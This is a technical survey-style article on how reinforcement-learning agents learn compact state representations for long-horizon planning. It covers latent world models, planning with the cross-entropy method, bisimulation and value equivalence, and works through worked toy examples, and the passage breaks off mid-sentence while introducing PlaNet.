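# Learning State Representations for Long-Horizon Planning in Reinforcement Learning, and Where They Fail

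## What a state representation is and what planning needs from it

Reinforcement learning studies how a program, called an agent, can learn to make a sequence of decisions, such as how to steer a dot around a simulated floor plan or move the joints of a robot arm. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent's environment as everything outside the agent. Many agents see their environment only through a camera. Camera images are hard to plan with because they contain many numbers, few of which matter for the task, so the agent first compresses each image into an internal description, called the state representation, and uses that to plan. Agents can now learn representations good enough to plan some tens of steps ahead, but the same agents often fail when the goal is a hundred or more steps away, partly because of what information the representation keeps and how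 it arranges that information.

### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a)$ that gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as about 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and about 0.00004 if it is 1,000 steps away, which suggests one reason distant goals are hard to learn from. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

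A rule for choosing actions is a policy, written $\pi$. The value function of a policy gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state onward:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies a recursion:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

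An agent that has $V^*$ and the transition function needs to look only one step ahead, because the value of the next state accounts for everything after it.

Much recent planning work replaces hand-written rewards with a goal, typically a picture of the desired situation. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim as reaching any state from any other in the fewest steps. If the agent receives a reward of $-1$ for each step until it reaches the goal, with $\gamma = 1$ and no randomness, then the optimal value of a state is minus its temporal distance to the goal, which is the fewest steps needed to get there.

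The agent usually learns offline, from a fixed archive of recorded episodes that contain images and actions and often no rewards. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, require only that the archive cover enough of what can happen, even if the recorded behaviour is poor. Training without rewards also makes a model reusable. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained a dynamics model and used it to reach goals, then used it without retraining to avoid a given state by flipping the sign of the quantity to minimise.

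### Observation and state

An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment. The state is everything about the present that affects the future, which can include much more than the observation. For example, a single photograph of a ball in mid-air shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) distinguishes the environment's hidden world state $w_t$, the observation $o_t$, and the agent's internal state $z_t$, which the agent updates after every step from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. If each observation reveals the whole world state, all three coincide and the problem is an MDP. Otherwise it is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the agent has to keep information from earlier steps in $z_t$.

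Benchmark designers often make a task easier by letting the agent determine its state from a single observation. In OGBench's image-based mazes, Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the agent can work out its position from one image; without the colours, it might need memory. Maes and colleagues give their model a history of three frames on most tasks where objects move, but only one frame on a navigation task where the overhead view shows the agent's position.

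Images also contain information that planning doesn't need. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that most of the variation in video comes from viewpoint, lighting, texture, sensor noise and background clutter, and that nearly all of this variation is irrelevant to control. On that account, a world model should compress its input by keeping the physical and causal structure that decisions depend on and discarding the rest. The hard part is telling the two apart before anyone has specified a task.

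### Encode, predict, score, replan

In a latent world model two trained networks do the work. The encoder $E$ turns an observation into a latent state, a vector that the planner can handle. In LeWorldModel, which learns its state by predicting what comes next, an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 192 numbers. The predictor $F$ takes a latent state and an action and returns an estimate of the next latent state. Planning toward a goal image then runs in a loop:

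1. Encode the current image and the goal image, which gives $z_t = E(o_t)$ and $z_g = E(o_g)$.
2. Take a candidate sequence of actions and roll the predictor forward, $\hat z_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t)$, then $\hat z_{t+2} = F(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$, and so on for $H$ steps. Each prediction becomes the input to the next one. This chain is a rollout, and $H$ is the planning horizon.
3. Score the end of the rollout with a planning cost, most simply the squared distance to the goal, $\lVert \hat z_{t+H} - z_g \rVert^2$.
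4. After comparing many candidates, execute the first action or first few actions of the best one, take a new image, and go back to step 1.

Replanning from fresh observations is called model predictive control (MPC). It is used because the predictor's small errors accumulate along the rollout, and starting again from a new image removes them. How often to replan depends on preference and computing budget. Sobal and colleagues replan after every action and score a plan by summing the distance to the goal over every predicted step. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) also describes a planner that executes one action at a time, but it scores only the final predicted state. Maes and colleagues predict in blocks of five actions, plan five blocks ahead, and execute all 25 actions before replanning.

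The cross-entropy method (CEM) is the standard way to generate the candidates in step 2. It draws action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution, rolls each one out, keeps the few with the lowest cost, re-centres the distribution on those and draws again. Maes and colleagues sample 300 sequences per round, keep the best 30, and repeat for up to 30 rounds on one task and 10 on the others. The mean of the final distribution is the plan. Thirty rounds require 9,000 rollouts for a single decision. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, count the same number for the CEM planner they compare against. Even so, CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan, and it gets weaker as the number of action dimensions grows.

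Sommer and Schilling replace the distance in the planning cost with a value function learned from the recorded trajectories, which estimates how many steps remain between a latent state and the goal. This is a practical use of the recursion for $V^*$. A 25-step plan cannot reach a goal 100 steps away, but if the value at its last state is a fair estimate of the remaining 75 steps, the planner can still head in the right direction.

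### Two rooms and a door

A small floor plan shows how much the choice of cost function matters. Two rooms of 10 by 10 cells are separated by a wall one cell thick, with a door in the bottom row. The agent moves one cell per step, up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. It starts in the top row of the left room, next to the dividing wall, and its goal is the cell directly opposite on the other side. The goal is 2 cells away in a straight line, but the shortest path takes 20 steps: nine down, two through the door and nine up.

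If a planner scores plans by the straight-line distance from their end point to the goal, a plan that ends at the doorway looks much worse than one that leaves the agent against the wall. The doorway is exactly halfway along the shortest route, but it is about 9 cells from the goal. No plan of 18 steps or fewer scores better than standing still, and exactly one of the roughly 275 billion 19-step plans does.

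If the planner instead scores each cell by the number of steps left to the goal, the difficulty disappears. The start scores 20, the cell below it 19 and the doorway 10, so a planner that looks one step ahead reaches the goal. In both cases the agent's state contains its exact position and its predictions are perfect, so a planner can fail with an accurate state and an accurate model if the cost is wrong. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) makes the same point about coordinates, since the Euclidean distance between two positions is the same with or without a barrier between them. Learned latent states can have a similar problem. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that LeWorldModel's success on a two-room task fell from about 90% for goals 25 steps away to below 30% for goals 75 steps away.

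### Why not plan over the pixels

With 4 actions and 50 steps there are $4^{50}$ action sequences, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, which is too many for any computer to try. But the two-room floor plan has only 201 cells, so the agent can work backwards from the goal with the recursion for $V^*$, using 50 sweeps over 201 states and 4 actions, or 40,200 small calculations. This takes far less computation because all sequences that arrive at the same cell face the same remaining problem, which the agent needs to solve only once per cell.

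That trick depends on recognising a cell when it comes up again. With raw images, a flicker in the lighting or a little sensor noise produces a different picture of the same place, so an agent that treats every distinct picture as a distinct state will almost never visit a state twice.

Planners that sample, such as CEM, do not enumerate states, but they still need a lot of computation to plan in pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so 9,000 rollouts of five predicted frames each would mean generating roughly 6.8 billion numbers per decision. With 192 numbers per latent state, the figure is 8.6 million. Pixel difference can also be a poor measure of how close a state is to the goal. You et al. cite earlier robotics work in which large objects, such as the robot arm itself, dominated the pixel difference between the current image and the goal image. The problem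 is starker in the two-room task, where the agent is a dot a few pixels wide on a plain background. Once the dot no longer overlaps its place in the goal image, the pixel difference is the same whether the dot is 10 pixels away or 100, so a planner that minimises it gets no information about which way to move.

A compact state should give nearly the same vector for the same situation, take little compute to predict, and place situations a few steps apart close together. In *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) add a harder requirement. Distances between far-apart states must also be accurate, or the planner has no guidance over long horizons. They also warn that CEM finds good plans reliably only when the model's predictions are accurate over the whole planning horizon.

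Calling a state representation "compact" can be misleading. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* encodes each image as 256 patches of 1,280 numbers, or 327,680 in all, more than twice as many as a 224 × 224 colour image contains. Any advantage over pixels in this case must therefore come from how the encoder arranges the information.

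### The tasks that recur

TwoRoom is a continuous version of the floor plan above. A dot must travel from one room to a target in the other through a single door. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, calls it the simplest of the environments used to test LeWorldModel, with two-dimensional actions and no randomness. In Push-T, the agent must push a T-shaped block across a flat surface to a target position and angle, and it cannot pull the block. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must reach a given pose.

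Park and colleagues built OGBench, a benchmark suite for offline goal-reaching with 8 types of environment and 85 datasets. In its AntMaze tasks, the agent controls a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints and has to learn both how to walk and how to get through a maze. The longest of these tasks take about 1,000 steps. In the Cube tasks, a robot arm picks up and arranges one to four blocks, in up to about 400 steps. Most of the latent-planning experiments use the single-cube version.

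Success rates on these tasks mean little without the goal offset. A typical test takes one frame of a recorded episode as the start and a later frame as the goal, and the offset is the number of steps between them. When Singh ran the released LeWorldModel weights on TwoRoom, the agent reached 84% of goals 25 steps ahead with a budget of 50 steps, but only 14% of goals 100 steps ahead with a budget of 150. The offset is still a rough guide to difficulty because, as You and colleagues point out, an agent can travel far or hardly move in the same number of recorded steps.

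When a planner of this kind fails, the outcome looks much the same whatever the cause, because the dot never gets through the door. Finding the cause means asking several separate questions. Does the latent state keep the distinctions that matter for choosing actions? Do the predictions stay accurate when the predictor runs on its own output for dozens of steps? Does a lower planning cost mean fewer steps to go? When a search picks the best of thousands of imagined futures, is that plan good, or does it only look good because of a flaw in the model? How much recorded experience does it take to get all of this right?

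## Which distinctions between situations a compact state must keep

An encoder that reduces 150,528 pixel values to 192 numbers must give many different images the same or nearly the same vector. Whether this does harm depends on which images share a vector. Theorists have defined several exact conditions under which two situations may share a state, and these conditions group situations differently even in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

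### A key, a door and a lamp

Suppose an agent can move left or right in a corridor of five cells, and stays put if it walks into either end. A key lies in cell 1, and the agent picks it up on arriving there. Cell 5 has a locked door. If the agent enters cell 5 with the key, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends; otherwise it receives no reward and the episode continues. A lamp turns on or off at random at every step and affects nothing. Each observation shows the agent's cell, whether it holds the key, and whether the lamp is lit.

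An agent without the key can be in cells 2 to 5, and an agent with the key can be in cells 1 to 4. That makes eight combinations, which the lamp doubles to 16 non-terminal observations. N3 means "cell 3, no key" and K3 means "cell 3, with key". The reward is one step from K4, two from K3, three from K2 and four from K1. Without the key, the distance rises from five steps at N2 to eight at N5, because the agent must walk to the key and back. All eight combinations are at different distances from the reward.

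### The Markov property and bisimulation

The previous section applied the Markov assumption to the environment. It can equally apply to the agent's compressed state $z_t$:

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots)$$

A compressed state is Markov if, given the current state and action, earlier ones don't help predict the next state. If the camera did not show the key, position alone would not be Markov, because stepping right from cell 4 would end the episode if the agent had already visited cell 1 and otherwise leave it at a locked door. The Markov property is too weak to serve as a standard, though, because an encoder that reports only the lamp satisfies it, and so does one that gives every observation the same vector.

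Bisimulation is stricter. Li, Walsh and Littman, who in 2006 sorted the existing standards into one family, named it model-irrelevance. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, restates their definition as two equations. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ may share a class only if, for every action $a$ and every class $C$,

$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a)$$

$$\sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s_2, a)$$

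The reward equation compares the states' immediate rewards, and the transition equation compares only the classes of states they lead to. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh et al., 2026) applies the same conditions to whole histories of observations and actions when the agent sees only part of the world. It also notes that bisimulations are not unique, since a partition that keeps every history separate trivially satisfies the conditions. The coarsest bisimulation is the useful one, and an agent that treats its classes as states can still act optimally.

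One way to find the coarsest partition is to group states with equal immediate rewards, then keep splitting any group whose members lead to different groups. In the corridor, only a step right from K4 gives a reward, so the first pass separates K4 from everything else. Of the remaining states, only K3 can move into K4, so K3 splits off next. K2 follows, then K1, then N2, which can reach K1, then N3 and N4, which leaves N5 by itself. The lamp never causes a split, because observations that differ only in the lamp give the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. The 16 observations therefore form 8 classes.

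The splitting starts from the one state that gives a reward. If the agent never opened the door in the recorded episodes, every recorded reward is zero, so the first pass puts all 16 observations in one group. Every action then leads from that group back to itself, and both equations hold. Whenever no rewards are observed, the coarsest bisimulation is a single class. This is a problem for most latent planners, because they learn from reward-free data. The transition equation alone has the same trivial solution, so a network trained only to make its own next state predictable can succeed by mapping every observation to one vector, a failure known as collapse.

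### Merging by value and by action

Some standards permit more merging because they compare states only by how well an agent can do from them, not by where they lead. They use the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the total discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that follows policy $\pi$ afterwards.

| Standard | Two situations may share a class if | Classes in the corridor |
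|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation (model-irrelevance) | every action gives the same reward and the same chances of moving to each class | 8 |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | every action has the same value under every policy | 8 |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | every action has the same value if the agent acts optimally afterwards | 8 |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | the best action is the same and has the same value | 8 |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | the best action is the same | 2 |

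Li, Walsh and Littman proved that these standards are nested, so a merge that satisfies one row satisfies every row below it. Four of them agree in the corridor only because its eight combinations have eight different values. In a larger building, two spots might both be seven steps from the exit and also be equally far from it after any given move, so they would share a $Q^*$-class. Bisimulation keeps them apart if the same longer detour hits a dead end from one spot but not from the other.

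$\pi^*$-irrelevance groups the 16 observations into two classes, "no key" and "key". The rule "go left with no key, go right with the key" is optimal from all 16, so an agent that already has this rule needs only one bit of information about the world.

The same bit is much less useful to an agent that has to plan. A step left from N2 always yields the key, and a step left from N3, N4 or N5 never does, so no single transition probability is correct for the whole class N. A model over classes has to average over the members of each class. With equal weights, it gives every step left in N a one in four chance of finding the key and every step right in K a one in four chance of opening the door. The two-class state is also not Markov. An agent that has gone left three times and still has no key must have started in N5, so its next step left is certain to succeed, but the averaged model still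 gives a one in four chance.

Suppose a planner uses this model to choose the best five-step plan from N2. The correct plan is one step left and then four steps right, but the averaged model gives it a success probability of $0.25 \times (1 - 0.75^4) \approx 0.17$. The model gives two steps left and three right a higher probability, $(1 - 0.75^2)(1 - 0.75^3) \approx 0.25$, and gives three left and two right the same. The planner therefore picks one of these two plans, and both leave the agent short of the door.

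In this corridor, solving the averaged model for a rule instead of a fixed sequence would still produce the right rule, but that is not guaranteed elsewhere. Abel reports Li, Walsh and Littman's theorem that the first four standards preserve the optimal policy and that $\pi^*$-irrelevance does not always do so, yet his summary table lists $\pi^*$-irrelevance with zero loss of value. The two statements are compatible if the table means that an optimal rule over $\pi^*$-classes always exists, and the theorem means that an agent solving the merged problem may not find it.

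*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) helps explain why bisimulation is a safer basis for planning than looser abstractions. Value iteration in a model built on merged states gives the same answer as repeatedly fitting action values with functions that are constant on each class. Realizability means that $Q^*$ is among the functions the agent can represent. Completeness means that applying one step of the value recursion to any representable function gives another representable function, and the paper's guarantees for the fitting procedure require it. $Q^*$-irrelevance ensures realizability because it makes $Q^*$ constant on each class. Bisimulation also ensures completeness, because states with equal rewards and equal chances of reaching each class get equal updates. The two-class corridor satisfies neither condition. With a discount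 factor of 0.9, the true optimal values in N range from 0.48 to 0.66, but the averaged model assigns 0.53 to all of them.

### Judging the model by its value updates

The standards so far decide which states to merge. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead judge a whole model by the calculations that a planner will do with it. The basic calculation is the Bellman update, which takes any function $v$ over states and a policy $\pi$ and returns

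$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim P}\left[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \right]$$

Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same update computed with a learned model, and let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of functions. The model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ if $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

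A value-equivalent model can be quite wrong about the world. Let $\Pi$ contain "always left" and "always right" and let $\mathcal{V}$ contain only $V^*$. A model in which the lamp never flickers is value-equivalent, since $V^*$ does not depend on the lamp. A value-equivalent model can also be wrong about where the agent moves. A step right from K2 really leads to K3, which is worth 0.9. A model in which the same step leads to K4 (worth 1) with probability about 0.47, and leaves the agent in K2 (worth 0.81) otherwise, gives the same average value, which is the only number the planner uses.

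Adding policies or functions rules out more of these models. If $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ cover all policies and all functions, only a perfect model remains, or no model at all if the agent's network cannot represent a perfect one. Grimm and colleagues also bound how quickly the set of models shrinks. The corridor has 16 observations, a finished state and two actions, so its transition table has 544 free numbers. With the two constant policies in $\Pi$, each additional linearly independent function lowers the bound on how many remain free by 34. Seventeen such functions fix the whole table, including the lamp.

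"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" tests the idea on models too small to be accurate. It fits transition models of limited capacity to data from a random policy in two ways. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, aims to predict the next state correctly, while the value-equivalent method minimises the error in value updates. It then learns a policy in each model and runs it in the real environment. On a four-room grid and on Catch, a simple ball-catching game, the value-equivalent models did better in every setting, most clearly when capacity was tightest. They also mostly did better on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, where both the model and the value functions were neural networks. The environments are tiny, but the advantage should apply more widely, because a model with too little capacity has to get something wrong and maximum likelihood doesn't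 account for which errors affect planning. The paper also proves that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model when one is available.

### From classes to distances

Exact merging is rarely possible with camera images because, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, it requires some situations to be exactly alike. Merging within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ avoids this problem, but the worst-case loss grows quickly with the horizon. If an agent merges states whose $Q^*$ values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the paper gives a worst-case loss of $2\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $R_{\max} = 1$, that is $200\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $20{,}000\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1% of the largest possible total reward, $\varepsilon$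 must be at most 0.0005 in the first case and 0.00005 in the second. A tolerance also makes the classes ambiguous, because A can be close enough to B, and B to C, without A being close enough to C.

A bisimulation metric avoids classes altogether and gives every pair of states a distance. *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the version due to Ferns, Panangaden and Precup as

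$$d(s_1, s_2) = \max_a \Big( (1-c)\,\lvert R(s_1,a) - R(s_2,a) \rvert + c\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_2,a);\, d\big) \Big)$$

Here $c$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The definition of $d$ includes $d$ itself, and repeated updating solves for it. Bisimilar states are at distance zero.

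In the corridor with $c = 0.9$, two observations that differ only in the lamp are at distance 0. K4 and K3, which are one step apart, are at distance 0.19. N5 and N4 are also one step apart but far from the reward, and their distance is only 0.076. Each extra step away from the reward multiplies the distance between neighboring cells by about 0.9, so for cells 100 steps farther out it would shrink by a factor of nearly 40,000. A metric of this kind is therefore least sensitive far from the reward, where a long-horizon planner starts.

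Deep bisimulation for control (DBC; Zhang and colleagues, 2020) turns the metric into a training loss. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes how DBC and four related methods work. DBC takes two recorded observations and computes a target distance, which is the difference between their rewards plus the distance between the model's predictions of their next latent states. It then adjusts the encoder to make the distance between the two latent vectors match the target. DBC predicts each next latent state as a Gaussian distribution because a variant of the Wasserstein distance has a closed formula for Gaussians.

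Each shortcut has a drawback. Taking the maximum over actions is impractical, so these methods compare states under the agent's current policy. Suppose the policy walks left when the lamp is lit. Two observations that differ only in the lamp then lead to different places, and the encoder learns to keep the lamp. Luo and colleagues show that the policy-based metric can fail to remove noise even if the policy is optimal. The recorded rewards also come from older policies, and the transition model has errors. In *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) say that accurate, unbiased and scalable estimates have been hard to obtain for continuous states and actions, and propose a variant that they can estimate without bias.

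### Tests with distracting backgrounds

The usual test adds irrelevant variation to simulated robot tasks, such as a video playing behind the robot. Luo and colleagues compared the five metric methods with two baselines on 370 combinations of task and noise. The agent receives joint positions and velocities in 20 of the tasks and images in the other 14. One baseline, soft actor-critic (SAC), learns a policy from rewards with no representation loss. The other, DeepMDP, adds one loss for predicting the reward and another for predicting the next latent state, which Luo and colleagues call self-prediction.

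DBC consistently did worst of the seven methods. SimSR, a metric method that also uses self-prediction, led on most tasks without images, and RAP, another metric method, led on most tasks with images. But much of SimSR's lead came from parts of the method other than its metric. When Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation, a standard rescaling of a network's activations, to DeepMDP, its score on a hard finger-turning task rose from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, compared with 885 for SimSR. On a four-legged running task, it rose from 381 to 891, compared with 847 for SimSR.

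They also isolated the metric. One encoder served the agent, and a separate encoder, trained on the same data, learned only from the loss under test. To score it they compared two average distances in latent space, $D_{\text{same}}$ between observations of the same task state under different noise and $D_{\text{other}}$ between unrelated observations:

$$\text{denoising factor} = \frac{D_{\text{other}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{other}} + D_{\text{same}}}$$

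A perfect encoder scores 1. Metric losses alone removed some noise but less than self-prediction alone, and adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement. The results also cast doubt on earlier evidence for metric learning, because greyscale video backgrounds, the usual test in those papers, were not much harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a clean background.

VIBES, a method from Freed and colleagues, aims at bisimulation without computing any distances. It trains two networks to predict the next latent state: one receives only the current latent state and the action, while the other, an adversary, receives the entire history. If the encoder discards information that helps predict the next latent state, the adversary predicts better. The encoder's loss is that advantage plus the error in predicting rewards. Freed and colleagues prove that if some encoder can make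 both predictions exact, and the data cover all histories and actions, then every optimal solution of this objective is a bisimulation.

Their own implementation cannot meet that condition, as they acknowledge, because the encoder adds a small fixed amount of noise to its output, which makes exact sufficiency impossible. For the actual method they prove a weaker result, that the objective measures how much the history still adds to the latent state's predictions of the reward and the next latent state. Neither theorem implies that the encoder discards distractors, since an encoder that remembers everything also meets their criteria. The noise pushes the encoder to forget by limiting how much the latent state can carry, but they support this only with experiments.

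On the Distracting Control Suite, where videos play behind the robot while its colours and the camera angle change, agents trained for 500,000 steps and were tested on unseen videos. VIBES averaged 701 over six tasks. HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation-based method, averaged 599, and DBC 68. DreamerV3, a leading agent whose model learns by reconstructing images, averaged 277. Without the adversary, VIBES still averaged 606, slightly more than any rival. That version consists mostly of reward prediction, self-prediction and a limited latent state, so the result agrees fairly well with Luo and colleagues' finding about which ingredients matter. Removing the adversary hurt more on a tap-turning task for a simulated robot arm, where two of six training runs then failed to learn.

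Freed and colleagues also examined what each latent space is organised around, using robot-arm tasks with indoor photographs as backgrounds. They took frames from many episodes and found each frame's nearest neighbours in latent space, excluding frames from the same episode. On a cube-lifting task, 41% of DreamerV3's neighbours shared the frame's background, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% by chance. DreamerV3 still scored slightly higher on both arm tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant and it used about three times as many parameters. An agent with enough capacity can therefore encode the background and still lift the cube.

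### MuZero and TD-MPC2

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to the Go program AlphaZero, learns a state by value equivalence on a large scale. Like other latent world models it has an encoder and a predictor, but no loss asks the latent states to resemble anything. For each of $K$ predicted steps, training compares three outputs with their targets:

1. the predicted reward, with the reward that the agent actually received;
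2. the predicted policy, with the share of visits that MuZero's tree search gave each action;
3. the predicted value, with several steps of real reward plus the search's own value estimate at the end of them.

Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero as applying value equivalence with many policies and many functions, and suggest that this breadth may explain why it outperforms similar agents. Their follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), shows that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in value equivalence, according to the summary in *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023).

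In the corridor, predicting reward over five steps would not distinguish N3, N4 and N5, because the reward is at least six steps away from all three. The policy target is "left" for all three, so the latent state can learn to distinguish them only from the value targets, which at that distance are mostly estimates.

A model that is value equivalent for the policies that collected its data may be wrong about others, which matters because planning consists of trying out other policies. He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the model's forecasts of total reward with the true totals. Even for the agent's own policy, errors grew steadily from near zero for short forecasts up to the training length of 10, 10 and 5 steps, respectively. They then evaluated every possible action sequence of 8,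 4 and 4 steps from sampled states. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the forecast. Models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so a search in such a model will tend to overlook improvements.

To see what the model contributes to planning, He and colleagues replaced the learned value estimates at the end of each search path with random rollouts inside the model. They ran the search with and without MuZero's policy network, which normally steers the search toward familiar actions. Without that guidance, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did far worse than the same search with a perfect simulator. With guidance, planning beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The test is harsh because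 MuZero normally plans with its value estimates, but it suggests that the policy network both saves time and keeps the search where the model is reliable.

He and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to agents with additional losses. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023 for continuous control, is one such agent. It trains its encoder on rewards and values, as MuZero does, and also requires each predicted latent state to match the encoding of the observation that followed. It then searches a few steps ahead and uses a value function to estimate the return beyond that. The matching loss trains the model to predict every feature of the latent state, whether or not the current policy's rewards depend on it. He and colleagues conjecture that such richer signals generalise better when data are scarce, but did not test this.

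### One reward or every goal

A state that keeps only what one reward depends on can be very small, but it can fail badly when the reward changes. If the corridor's door had no lock, cell 5 would give the reward whether or not the agent had the key. The coarsest bisimulation would then have four classes, one for each distance from the door, and the key would be as irrelevant as the lamp. An encoder that had learned this state perfectly would be useless once someone put the lock back, because it could not distinguish K4 from N4. Freed and colleagues accept this limit for VIBES. Information the encoder discards for one task may be essential to another, so the agent must relearn its representation whenever the reward changes.

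Value equivalence also demands more of the model as goals are added. Each new goal adds a value function to $\mathcal{V}$, and each function that is not a weighted sum of the earlier ones constrains the model further. Serving every conceivable goal requires the complete model, including the lamp. Grimm and colleagues also describe a less demanding case. If the agent computes values as weighted sums of a fixed set of features, a model that gives the right updates for the features gives the right updates for all their weighted sums. With 192 features, the model has to be right about 192 functions, however many goals the agent may later receive. But the guarantee doesn't cover goals whose value functions are not such sums, and somebody has to choose the features before knowing the goals.

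Another option is to learn the state from several tasks. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh and colleagues, measures an abstraction by how much it reduces, on average, the time needed to solve a new decision problem from a family of related ones. According to Abel, their algorithm picks the abstraction that maximises this speed-up on a set of source problems. The chosen abstraction can keep track of the key if some of the source problems have locks.

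Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, treats the amount of detail as something the agent can adjust while it learns. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory behind lossy compression, finds the code with the least distortion for a given number of bits. Rosas measures distortion with a bisimulation metric over pairs of states and actions, and gives states and actions separate bit budgets. He proves that the error in the agent's value estimates is at most

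$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\big)$$

where the learning error measures how far the agent is from having solved the compressed problem, and the abstraction error measures what the compression distorts. This suggests a rule. The agent begins with a coarse state and refines it when the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, because past that point more practice on the coarse problem gains little.

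He tested the rule on three small grid tasks, one of them a fully observable task called DoorKey in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Exact state bisimulation compressed none of the three. The adaptive method reached optimal performance while keeping 32% of the effective state-action pairs in a four-room maze, 16% in a taxi task and 13% in DoorKey, where the saving came about equally from states and actions. Bisimulation keeps every difference in value, while the adaptive method tolerates errors that don't change the best action, so its compression falls between the corridor's eight classes and its two. Like VIBES, the method needs a new code for each new reward, because its distortion depends on the reward. All the experiments used problems small enough to list every state in a table.

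None of these methods helps planners that learn from archives without rewards and then receive a goal image. A picture of the corridor shows the lamp either lit or dark, so a planner that tries to match the picture will treat the lamp as part of the goal unless the encoder has already dropped it. Without rewards, the only sign that the lamp doesn't matter is that it changes by itself and the agent cannot affect it. An encoder could drop whatever the agent cannot influence, but this would sometimes discard the goal. In the Distracting Control Suite's version of Reacher, the target's position varies from episode to episode and the arm cannot move it. VIBES, which keeps whatever predicts reward, scored 930 there, compared with 598 for the best earlier method. Freed and colleagues suspect that the other methods concentrated on what the arm could influence and lost track of the target.

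## Learning a state by predicting what comes next

A dataset without rewards still records what followed each action, and an encoder can learn from that. Some world models predict the next image, so their latent state must hold the information needed to reconstruct it. Others predict only the next latent state. Neither kind of training depends on a task, but each keeps some distinctions between states and loses others. A planner can use the result only if it keeps the distinctions that matter for the planner's task.

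### Predicting the next image

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber first trained an agent's autoencoder to compress each frame into a short vector and reconstruct the frame from it. They then trained a recurrent network to predict the next vector from the current one and the action. The encoder had already finished training, so predictability had no influence on which features it kept.

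PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains the two together. Apart from a term for predicting rewards, its loss at each step is roughly

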